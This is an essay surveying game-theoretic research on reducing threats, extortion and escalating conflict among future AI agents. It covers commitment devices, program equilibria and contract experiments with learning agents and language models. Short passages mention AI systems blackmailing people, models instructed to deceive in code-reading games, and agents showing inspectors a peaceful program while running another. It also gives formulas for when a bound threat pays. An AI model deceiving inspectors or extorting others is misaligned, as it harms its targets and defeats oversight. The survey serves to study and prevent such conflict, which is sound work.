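# Changing the surroundings of future agents to make threats and escalation less likely

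## Threats, escalation and the surroundings that encourage them

A threat is a declared intention to harm another agent unless it does what the threatener demands. Escalation is a sequence in which each side answers the other's hostile act with a stronger one. Scholars of war, crime and bargaining have long studied both, and game theorists began to model them mathematically in the 1950s. A small group of researchers has since applied that work to future agents, especially advanced AI systems that act for themselves or for the people, firms and states that run them. These researchers ask how people could change the conditions under which such agents will meet so that the agents gain less from threats and escalation.

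Concern about s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, motivates much of this work. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into side effects of pursuing some other goal, harm that an agent causes on purpose, and suffering in nature that nobody relieves. Conflict between AI systems falls into the second category, even if none of the systems values suffering for its own sake. Systems that fail to compromise may inflict harm as a tactic, and all of them may end up worse off than if they had made a deal. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The case for working on them anyway rests largely on the size of the harm and on how few people are trying to prevent it.

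Much smaller cases have the same structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, describes systems that threaten people with the release of private information and systems that hack other systems to limit their resources.

### Where the proposal comes from

Tobias Baumann's *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021) includes research on bargaining and escalating conflicts among its options. As part of this research, people would work out how best to reshape the conditions that future agents will face, to keep their conflicts from escalating. Baumann writes little more under that heading, and he calls this class of interventions somewhat more speculative.

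Present-day societies ban extortion and enforce the ban, which Baumann thinks works fairly well. He wants legal research on how to keep such laws in force when circumstances change radically, and on how to apply comparable rules to states, multinational companies and entirely new kinds of actor. Where no law applies directly, he suggests conventions, such as a United Nations agreement against using AI for threats. He also considers distributing future technology so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, but admits that it is hard to see how anyone would do it.

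The central question in *Research priorities for preventing threats*, an earlier list of his, is which circumstances are necessary or sufficient for rational agents to abstain from making threats or from carrying them out. He also asks whether advanced AI systems could bind themselves in advance to carry out a threat, and how to prevent this. Other questions are whether a payment system could check if a payer is being extorted before releasing the money, and what would punish an extortionist once powerful AI has changed who can punish whom. He guesses that extortion is rare today mainly because it is illegal, and asks whether anything comparable would survive. He calls the practical fixes "hacky" and asks where they would stop working.

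### Surroundings and values

Baumann treats improving values as a separate project, and he thinks the values of future decision-makers are arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. An agent that dislikes harming others will make fewer threats whatever its surroundings, which raises the question of why anyone should work on the surroundings at all.

The best reason to change agents' surroundings is that nobody controls the values of every agent. Writing about cooperation in general, Hammond and colleagues argue that remedies that require changing agents' objectives will probably not help if private, self-interested actors build those agents independently. A court, an inspection regime or a payment system that refuses certain transfers affects everyone who has to deal with it, whatever they want. The drawback is that somebody has to maintain these systems, and Baumann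 worries that the rule of law might break down in the most extreme scenarios.

A stylised account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how circumstances alone can determine whether a dispute ends in war. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the United States a choice between a military strike on Cuba and a naval blockade. After a strike, the Soviet Union must fight or back down, and it fights because backing down in the face of a direct attack would be worse for it than a limited fight. After a blockade, the Soviet Union must decide whether to run it, and its ships stay away because the United States would fight if they tried. Both governments want the same things in either case, but only the strike leads to war, because the choice between a strike and a blockade changes which side has to take the next hostile step.

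In that example a participant chose the order of moves, but custom or rules often fix the order and much else. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) lists features of a negotiation that make it easier or harder to bind oneself to a demand. One is publicity. A negotiator who stakes a reputation on not giving way needs an audience that can see both the opening demand and the final result, so keeping either secret removes the tactic. Another is the number of other negotiations. A union that bargains with many employers can plausibly claim that conceding to one would hurt it with the others, while an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot make a similar claim.

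Schelling's remarks on the agenda of a negotiation apply most directly to extortion. He writes that protection against it depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". Suppose two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one would like to threaten a punitive tariff on a third product. If the other side's delegates aren't authorized to discuss third products, they can't negotiate over the threat. This rule doesn't change what either country wants, and as Schelling notes, the threat can still be made at another opportunity.

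Changes to an agent's surroundings are sometimes hard to separate from changes to the agent. An AI system's training environment is part of its surroundings, but it also shapes the system's later goals. A surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that threats will target something harmless, changes the agent itself, but it also gives other agents a different target. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of change require the cooperation of different people.

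### Extortion and deterrence

Extortion is a threat made to gain something the threatener has no claim to. A deterrent threat aims to prevent an attack or a breach of rules. Most people condemn extortion and accept a good deal of deterrence, but the mathematics is the same for both. Ellsberg (1968) uses a single payoff table for the two in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg calls this coercion, whatever its purpose.

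Making all threats unprofitable would also weaken the ones that protect people. A law against extortion is itself a threat of prison. If every threat were hollow, extortion would fail, but the police could not deter crime by threatening punishment, and a peaceful state could not discourage an invasion. *Research priorities for preventing threats* therefore limits several of its questions to "illegitimate" threats. It also asks what fraction of the expected harm comes from retaliatory threats and what fraction from extortion. Nobody knows the answer, but if retaliation accounts for most of the harm, even a perfectly enforced ban on extortion would leave most of the problem in place.

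A second, more useful distinction is between deterrence, which means keeping another agent from doing something, and compellence, which means making it do something. The online review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes an illustration from Schelling's book. If I park my car across your road, you decide whether we collide. If I find you in my way and threaten to ram you unless you move, I decide, and my position is weaker. Slantchev adds that a compellent threat needs a deadline. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador to the United Nations told the Soviets that he would wait for their answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this exceedingly bad strategy, because the Soviets only needed to stall until the missiles were operational.

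Extortion usually demands that the victim hand something over, so it is usually compellent. If that holds for future agents, surroundings that let a target delay its answer should weaken extortion more than they weaken a standing warning against attack. But extortion and compellence don't match perfectly. A racketeer who warns a rival to stay out of the neighbourhood is making a deterrent threat, but has no more right to make it than a kidnapper has to demand a ransom.

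### The one-shot threat game

In a simple example, a threatener demands something worth 10 to itself and 10 to the target. The target either yields or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat or drop the matter. Carrying it out loses the threatener 4 and the target 25, while dropping it leaves both with what they had at the start. These figures are illustrative, as are those below unless a source is named.

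We analyse such a game by starting at the end. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat only lowers the threatener's payoff by 4, so the threatener doesn't do it. The target can foresee this and therefore refuses. Since the threatener can foresee the refusal, it has no reason to make the threat.

This result relies on subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The threat game has a Nash equilibrium in which the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the target yields. The target would rather lose 10 than 25, and the threatener loses nothing by planning to punish because it never has to do so. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game, including the parts that play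 never reaches. The plan to punish fails this test because the threatener would abandon it after an actual refusal. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among powerful AI systems, by Jesse Clifton, concludes more generally that nobody carries out threats in a one-shot game between rational agents, because nobody has reason to believe them.

Threats sometimes work in practice, and the agenda gives several explanations. Agents that meet repeatedly can build a reputation for carrying out their threats. People also punish others even when they lose by doing so. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that the second player will accept any amount above zero, yet human players typically refuse unfair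 splits. AI systems might acquire a similar habit, either through humans who take part in their decisions or through training alongside other agents. A threatener can also commit itself by removing the option of backing down or by making that option worse for itself.

Ellsberg's lecture also lists tactics for a threatener, which can bind itself irrevocably or put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down. Two darker tactics are to leave the victim unsure what would be rational and to appear irrational. Actually being irrational works just as well, and Ellsberg's example is Hitler.

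Slantchev calculates how much a country can gain from a binding move. In his game, two countries each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he considers reasonable for a crisis, each country escalates with probability one fifth, so both escalate 4 per cent of the time and each has an expected payoff of −0.2. Suppose instead that one country first visibly and permanently removes its own option to retreat, so that it must answer escalation with escalation. The other country would then get −5 by escalating and −1 by giving way, so it gives way, and the first country gets 1 instead of −0.2.

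The example depends on the rival seeing the bridge burn and not having already burned its own. Surroundings that make binding moves hard to carry out or display therefore make it harder to threaten effectively. If both sides bind themselves at once, they may lock in incompatible commitments and cause the disaster that each hoped the other would back down to avoid.

### When a bound threatener gains

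Suppose that the threatener can bind itself before the target answers, so that refusal brings the harm automatically. Let G be the threatener's gain if the target yields, C the cost of carrying out the threat, K the cost of binding itself, and D the punishment it expects for having made the threat, successful or not. If the target yields with probability q, the threatener's expected result is

qG − (1 − q)C − K − D.

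Threatening pays when this is greater than zero, which rearranges to

q > (C + K + D) / (G + C).

With G = 10, C = 4, K = 1 and D = 0, the right-hand side is 5/14, or about 0.36. A threatener that expects more than about 36% of targets to yield therefore gains on average, even though it will have to carry out the threat against the rest. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change to the surroundings | Fraction | q must exceed |
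|---|---|---|
| None | 5/14 | 0.36 |
| Binding oneself is free (K = 0) | 4/14 | 0.29 |
| Binding oneself is harder (K = 3) | 7/14 | 0.50 |
| Carrying out the threat costs twice as much (C = 8) | 9/18 | 0.50 |
| Half the payment never arrives (G = 5) | 5/9 | 0.56 |
| Moderate expected punishment (D = 5) | 10/14 | 0.71 |
| Heavy expected punishment (D = 9) | 14/14 | 1.00 |

In the last row, threatening cannot be profitable because q would have to exceed 1. The same is true whenever K + D is at least as large as G. Raising C alone never achieves this. Even a very large C only brings the threshold close to 1, so threatening a target that is certain to yield remains profitable. Slantchev points out that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. A threatener that always gets its way therefore never incurs C. This is why measures that affect successful threats,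 by punishing them, blocking the payment or making it more burdensome to bind oneself, have a stronger effect than measures that only make the harm more burdensome to inflict.

The formula treats q as given, but the target influences it. In the game above, the target loses 10 if it yields and 25 if the threat is carried out. If it thinks the threatener is really bound with probability b, it loses 25b on average by refusing, so it should yield when b is above 0.4. If the threatened harm were 100, a b of just over 0.1 would be enough. A threatener with poor credibility can therefore compensate by threatening greater harm, which should worry anyone concerned with worst cases. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks what determines whether threateners choose big threats or small ones, and this trade-off is at least part of the answer.

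The list also includes the question of whether agents that can predict each other perfectly would ever carry out a threat. They would not if both used that ability, because a threatener that foresaw a refusal would not make the threat, and one that foresaw surrender would never have to act on it. But a reader's comment on the list points out that an agent can choose not to look. A threatener might announce that it will threaten regardless of what the target has committed to, and support the announcement by declining to inspect the target's program. A target can commit itself to refusing in the same way. Better means of prediction therefore help only if the agents have reason to use them.

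### The puzzle of costly war and the bargaining range

When a threatener carries out its threat, both parties end up worse off than if the threat had never arisen. Wars have the same feature, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of why they happen anyway. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, points out that because wars are costly, both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of the spoils the war produced. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a settlement that both preferred. It is not enough to say that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that no higher authority stood in the way.

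Such a settlement exists under broad conditions. Let A and B dispute a prize worth 1, let p be A's probability of winning a war, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each, measured against the value of the prize. A can expect p − c_A from fighting, so A prefers any larger share to war. B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so B prefers war only if A's share exceeds p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the combined costs of fighting.

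If A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, then A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.25. Both do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability that A would win, and both sides must accept that it exists, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can be fond of gambling: each must like half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the prize must be divisible, so that a settlement can fall inside the range. He regards all three assumptions as undemanding. Divisibility has drawn the most argument, since some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. Fearon replies that side payments, links to other issues, taking turns and lotteries can nearly always create intermediate settlements, and cites Mafia bosses who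 apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lot.

Powell (2006) finds that there is a bargain both sides prefer to war even when the prize cannot be divided. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with that probability offers both sides the same odds without the damage of fighting. But the loser of the lottery may decide to fight anyway. On this view, the underlying problem is that the sides cannot commit to accepting the result, even when the indivisible prize seems to be the obstacle.

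Differing estimates of strength do more damage. Suppose A still puts its chances at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.7 instead of the correct 0.4. A insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.55. These add up to more than 1, so no settlement satisfies both. In general, the range of acceptable settlements disappears once the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of war. Here those costs are 0.25, so the sides can still find a deal if their combined overconfidence is no more than that, and higher costs would leave room for larger errors.

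The costs also affect how much each side gets. If A raises B's cost from 0.15 to 0.3, the top of the bargaining range moves from 0.75 to 0.9, and A can press for a larger share even though its chances of victory have not changed. Threats extract concessions in this way, so a wide bargaining range does not guarantee a fair bargain.

Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) objects that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two pairs of states may face the same uncertainty and only one pair may fight, so explaining a particular war becomes like explaining why a coin came up heads. The objection matters less to someone who wants to prevent wars than to a historian, because reducing the chance of war is still useful. However, the outcome of a single crisis cannot settle whether a change in the surroundings worked.

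### What causes costly conflict, and which causes surroundings can affect

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of joint work with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton adapts Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligences, which are AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for every agent than some other outcome they could have reached, and assumes that agents maximise expected utility, meaning they pick whatever does best on average given their beliefs and goals. Clifton claims that the resulting list of causes is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

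One cause of conflict is private information. A country may attack its neighbour because it thinks a quick surrender is likely enough to justify the risk, and then find itself in a long war. If both had known how hard the other would fight, they could have settled. Talking alone does not solve this because, as Fearon stresses, a state may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or resolve, and everyone knows it. An agent may also withhold facts that would prove its strength because they would expose a weakness. Surroundings have a lot of influence here, since the available technology affects whether agents can prove what they claim, and rules about what the other side may do with the information affect whether they can prove it safely.

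Agents may also fail to reach a peaceful settlement because they cannot commit to one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard illustration, both players would sign a binding contract to cooperate, but none is available, so each betrays the other. Similarly, a declining power may attack a rising one because the rising power cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Contracts, courts and guarantors are part of the surroundings, so this cause of conflict can also be changed from outside. However, a technology that lets agents bind themselves to a treaty probably also makes it easier to bind themselves to a threat, and under the threat condition, lowering K from 1 to 0 in the table above made extortion easier to justify. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". Clifton warns that a partial improvement could increase the total losses from conflict,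 and mentions in support some modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group on s-risks, which is hard to weigh because it is unpublished.

The main text leaves indivisible stakes out of its scheme, on the ground that if rational agents fight over something they truly cannot share, no outcome exists that both would have preferred. An appendix includes them for cases in which a lottery would have been better for both agents but they have no way to hold one. Outsiders can help only in these cases, and the remedy is fairly simple. They can supply a fair lottery and someone to enforce the result, or make side payments possible.

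Fearon's list omits miscoordination because he assumes that agents will find a good settlement if one is available. Clifton drops this assumption. Two agents can each prefer peace, know everything relevant about the other's strength, and be able to make fully binding commitments, yet still clash because each has bound itself to a demand it expected the other to accept. More transparency about strength does not solve this, and stronger commitments can make it worse. Time to talk before anyone makes a binding move might help, as might an agreed procedure for handling incompatible demands.

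Some preferences, such as spite and a taste for gambling, also make conflict more likely. An agent that enjoys its rival's losses is less averse to conflict, and so accepts fewer settlements. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 1, suppose that A values each unit B loses at half a unit of its own. The smallest share A will accept rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. If B feels the same way about A, the largest share it will concede falls from 0.75 to about 0.67, and the bargaining range shrinks to a third of its width. Errors about strength that would previously have left room for a settlement now lead to war.

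Courts and inspectors cannot remove spite from an agent that already has it. They can only address the other causes, so that less depends on the width of the range. But Clifton points out that training can encourage spite. If it selects agents for doing better than their opponents, instead of for doing well, it rewards an agent that accepts a loss in order to inflict a bigger one. Evolutionary game theorists have offered the same explanation for spite in animals. Developers could look for such training environments and remove them, provided the resulting agents can still compete.

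## Devices that let agents bind themselves to a peaceful deal

Commitment devices address conflicts that arise because neither side can rely on the other to keep a peaceful deal. They bind an agent to a later action by removing its other options or making them less attractive. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from traffic. A car needs to cross several busy lanes, and a driver in one of them would make room if they could be sure the car would move on instead of staying in front. If the car can commit itself to moving on, it gets across and the driver loses almost nothing.

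Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments as unilateral or multilateral, and as unconditional or conditional. A state that scraps its missiles has committed itself unilaterally and unconditionally. If it instead binds itself to scrap them once its rival has scrapped its own, the commitment is unilateral and conditional. Two states that jointly bind themselves to scrap their missiles on a fixed date, whatever happens, have made a multilateral and unconditional commitment. Most contracts are multilateral and conditional, because each party's duties depend on what the other does.

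### Why conditions matter

An unconditional commitment is enough in the traffic example because only the crossing car has an incentive to misbehave, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players do. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
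| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gains 1. Both therefore defect and get −2, though both would prefer −1.

Suppose player A binds itself to cooperate no matter what. Player B then gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so B defects. A ends up with −3, which is worse than without the device. Now suppose A binds itself to cooperate if B has bound itself to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. B can no longer get 0, because A cooperates only if B has given up the option of defecting. B has to choose between −1 and −2, so it binds itself too.

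This works because B's own commitment is unconditional. When both commitments are conditional, they can become circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma bind themselves to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments, which don't determine which outcome happens.

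Their remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the action that results from it. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer of a known type. A tough lawyer is aggressive with everyone. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer and wants to be reasonable. Whatever the other spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative. If both spouses hire one, they cooperate, even though they play the game only once.

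### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied the same idea to software. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his construction.

1. Each player writes a program and submits it without seeing the other's.
2. Each program receives the full text of the other program as its input.
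3. It compares that text with its own. If the two are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.
4. The two outputs become the players' moves.

If both players submit this program, they both cooperate and get −1. If one player submits anything else, the two texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

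With exact matching, an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make the programs defect. Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that any rewrite with the same behaviour has this effect. Two developers who independently wrote programs with the same peaceful policy would therefore get −2 each. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and agents that can negotiate that closely have already solved much of the problem.

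A later design by Critch, Dennis and Russell replaces the comparison with a proof search. As Duclaux and colleagues explain, the program looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit this program, because its proof system only proves true statements. The program can also cooperate with programs whose text looks nothing like its own.

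Critch and his co-authors showed that two copies of the program will cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which seems circular. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the sentence itself. Here, the sentence is "both programs cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. The limit on proof length complicates the argument, but the conclusion still holds.

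The same logic can prevent peace even when agents cooperate by default. One program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, yet two copies of it defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question by proving that the more suspicious program exploits this one.

A program could run its opponent's code and copy the result, rather than prove anything about the opponent. But if both programs do only this, they never finish, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on. In Oesterheld's 2019 design, each program has a small random chance of cooperating immediately without running anything. If that chance is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, and two such programs always cooperate. The drawback is that each also cooperates 5 per cent of the time with a program that always defects.

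All of these designs are far from practical use. Glass recalls an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's code. Analyzing the code went so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random. Proof-based programs are also too slow to run, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what each one would do by proving theorems about it. This took about 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics for a small collection of very short programs. Nobody can yet prove comparable statements about a modern AI system, which consists mostly of learned numerical weights.

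### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues worked out how much conditional commitments could achieve in principle. Their theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of moves in which the players know each other's payoffs. For every such game, there is a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that are feasible and give each player at least its min-max payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of moves, or a lottery over combinations, produces them. A player's min-max payoff is the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. The devices are voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the original game.

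The lottery helps when two agents want something they cannot share. In one example, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. No single pair of moves gives both players more than 2, but a fair lottery over who relinquishes would give each 5 on average.

The devices can run this lottery without an outsider. Each player's device specifies the lottery it accepts and contains a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers, discard the whole-number part and use the remaining fraction to decide who relinquishes. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other cannot bias the result. If the devices specify different lotteries, each plays a move that holds the other player to its min-max payoff. Powell worried that the loser of such a lottery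 might fight anyway, but here the loser has already handed its move to the device.

The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will select them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one equilibrium gives each player −1, but another is mutual defection, which gives each −2. There is also an equilibrium in which a lottery gives one player −0.5 and the other −2, so only the first gains from having the devices. Each agent has reason to push for the equilibrium that favours it, and this can turn into a race to commit first. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with countless contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think that people who can talk beforehand will probably manage this, but that people who can't would find it hard.

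Duclaux and colleagues studied selection directly, using a library of eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found 21 extreme equilibria (roughly, the corner points of the full set), which fall into three groups: full cooperation, partial cooperation and universal defection. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation.

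This result is encouraging, but it depends on which programs are in the library. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two of the original pairings also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, and if the answer is the opposite of the one assumed, the figure for the original eight programs falls to 95.9 per cent. More importantly, these populations reach cooperation through repeated selection among many pairs of players, whereas two powerful agents in a single crisis might get only one attempt.

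### Escrow, pledges and contracts for AI agents

Commitment devices that people could build for AI agents look more like ordinary commercial arrangements. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list commitment devices among the technical systems outside agents that could shape how agents deal with each other. They compare such systems to traffic lights and roundabouts, and they compare changing the agents themselves to training drivers. They expect commitment devices to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

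Escrow is the simplest of these. Each side gives a deposit to a third party before the deal takes effect, and a side that breaks the deal forfeits its deposit to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting always gains 1, so any deposit larger than 1 makes cooperation the better choice for both players. Escrow only works if the deposit exceeds what an agent could gain by cheating, and an agent that could win everything with a surprise attack may own nothing valuable enough to deposit.

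An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others make it too. Suppose that each of ten agents would lose 4 by giving up a weapon, and that each weapon given up is worth 1 to every agent, including its owner. An agent that disarms alone has a net loss of 3, while each agent has a net gain of 6 if all ten disarm. If the pledges take effect only when all ten have signed, signing is safe and no agent can refuse and still benefit, but a single holdout can block the deal. With a threshold of eight, two agents can refuse without blocking the deal, and they gain 8 each while the eight signatories gain 4 each.

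Legal contracts are conditional commitments in the same sense, since each party's duty to honour the contract depends on the other's. AI agents are not legal persons, so a contract between two of them has to bind the people or companies behind them. Chan and colleagues suggest linking agents to a legal identity, which could provide evidence that an agent entered into a contract on behalf of a particular principal. The parties still need a court that has jurisdiction over both principals, and some of the most dangerous disputes would be between states or other actors that no court can compel.

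A smart contract is a program, usually on a shared digital ledger, that holds assets and releases them automatically when a condition is met, without a court. The program can only check facts that reach the ledger, so someone trustworthy still has to report whether a weapon was dismantled or a data centre shut down. Extortionists can use smart contracts just as easily to enforce their demands.

Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma will not cooperate if they can only bind themselves to side payments unilaterally, according to a result by Jackson and Wilkie cited in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Later designs therefore require both sides to accept a contract before it takes effect, or let the players build up payments step by step.

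### Experiments with contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts of this kind on AI agents that learn by trial and error. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract transfers 1.5 in reward from a defector to the other player. A lone defector gets −1.5 instead of 0, and a lone cooperator gets −1.5 instead of −3, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Signing benefits both players because each can expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

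A more general proof shows that every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible combined reward if a single agent proposes a contract, any other agent can veto it, and the contract can depend on everything that happens in the game. This is stronger than the folk theorem because it rules out equilibria with a lower combined reward. However, the proposer captures the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it could demand a signing fee of 1 and end up with 0, leaving the other player at −2, the same as without a contract. The guarantee no longer holds if more than one agent can propose contracts.

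The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five training runs for each set-up. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about investing in a shared fund, and three more complex environments. In Cleanup, for example, agents earn rewards by eating apples, but the apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. The contract lets agents pay for each piece of waste removed. In another game, an ambulance can pay the slow cars in front to let it through. Christoffersen and his co-authors compared contracts to selfish training, voluntary gifts, and a central controller trained to maximise the total reward.

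In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint outcome at all three group sizes, while selfish agents and agents that could give gifts did much worse. Standard training worked poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The researchers then had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. With this method, contracts did at least as well as the central controller in the three complex games, except in Harvest with two agents, where food was so plentiful that the agents had little conflict to resolve.

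These agents had a lot of help. The researchers designed a suitable contract for each game, and the agents chose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. The agents also couldn't break a contract, because the software changed their rewards automatically.

Tewolde and colleagues removed the first of these advantages by asking language models to write the contracts. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two) in four social dilemmas, and told each to maximise its own points. Each model proposed a contract, and the players voted on the proposals and could then accept or reject the winning contract.

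The models averaged 7 without any help and 80 with contracts, on a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 100 (everybody cooperates). Delegating decisions to a mediator gave 70, and playing repeatedly with the same partner gave 59. When the researchers simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful models, the score with contracts rose above 99.

Scores varied widely between models. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, which is more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 45. Most models also had trouble designing a good contract for a game in which one player has to trust the other to return an investment. Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. The models mostly avoided that outcome in these small games, but this is weak evidence about agents with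 much more at stake.

### Experiments in which players read each other's strategies

Other research tests whether language models can play the games that Tennenholtz described, which first requires them to understand an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

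These results are good for an ordinary game, but a 12 per cent error rate is high if a mistake means trusting an agent that is about to attack. The programs also came from a public library, and nobody had written them to deceive a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. Some copies had instructions to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. Each pair wrote programs over ten rounds, and each copy could see its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs soon stopped analysing the opponent's code and relied on simple reciprocity. Under simulated selection, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in this game, while pure score-maximisers took over in a more complex game about collecting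 coins. The results show that agents can cooperate when their code is readable, but not that readable code prevents deception. Repetition can also sustain cooperation when agents don't read each other's code, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-shot games.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. In each encounter, a language model interprets one player's strategy in light of the other's to determine whether that player shares a sum equally or keeps all of it. Among nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy that is worded differently, which avoids the brittleness of exact matching, but it can also misread one. The payoffs also meant that players sacrificed little by sharing, since receiving one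 share made up for giving about five.

The second- and third-placed strategies in this tournament clashed even though both favour cooperation. One shares only with strategies that cooperate conditionally, because unconditional cooperators also share with exploiters. The other treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator. Each strategy's policy counted as an offence under the other's rules, so each took everything when it had the chance. Agents with conditional commitments can therefore come into conflict because they disagree about what deserves punishment.

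### The program on display and the program that acts

The devices described so far work only if an agent's commitment controls what it does. An agent might show its real program, but its owner could overrule that program at the last moment or replace it after the inspection. The agent might also hand the decisive task to a different system. Chan and colleagues note that even two instances of the same model can behave differently, because they have different users, tools and memories. An inspector who has studied only the model therefore doesn't know enough to predict how a particular instance will act.

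An agent could also display a peaceful program while running a different one from the start. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they assumed perfect transparency, an assumption also built into the original program games. Economists have studied a related problem in which a player hires a representative whose instructions the opponent can't see. Kalai and colleagues report disagreement about whether such hidden instructions can change the outcome.

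Certification could narrow both gaps. Chan and colleagues propose systems that issue, check and withdraw claims about a particular instance of an agent, such as which tools it can use. Other agents would still have to trust the certifier, and would need some way to know that nothing about the instance had changed since the last check.

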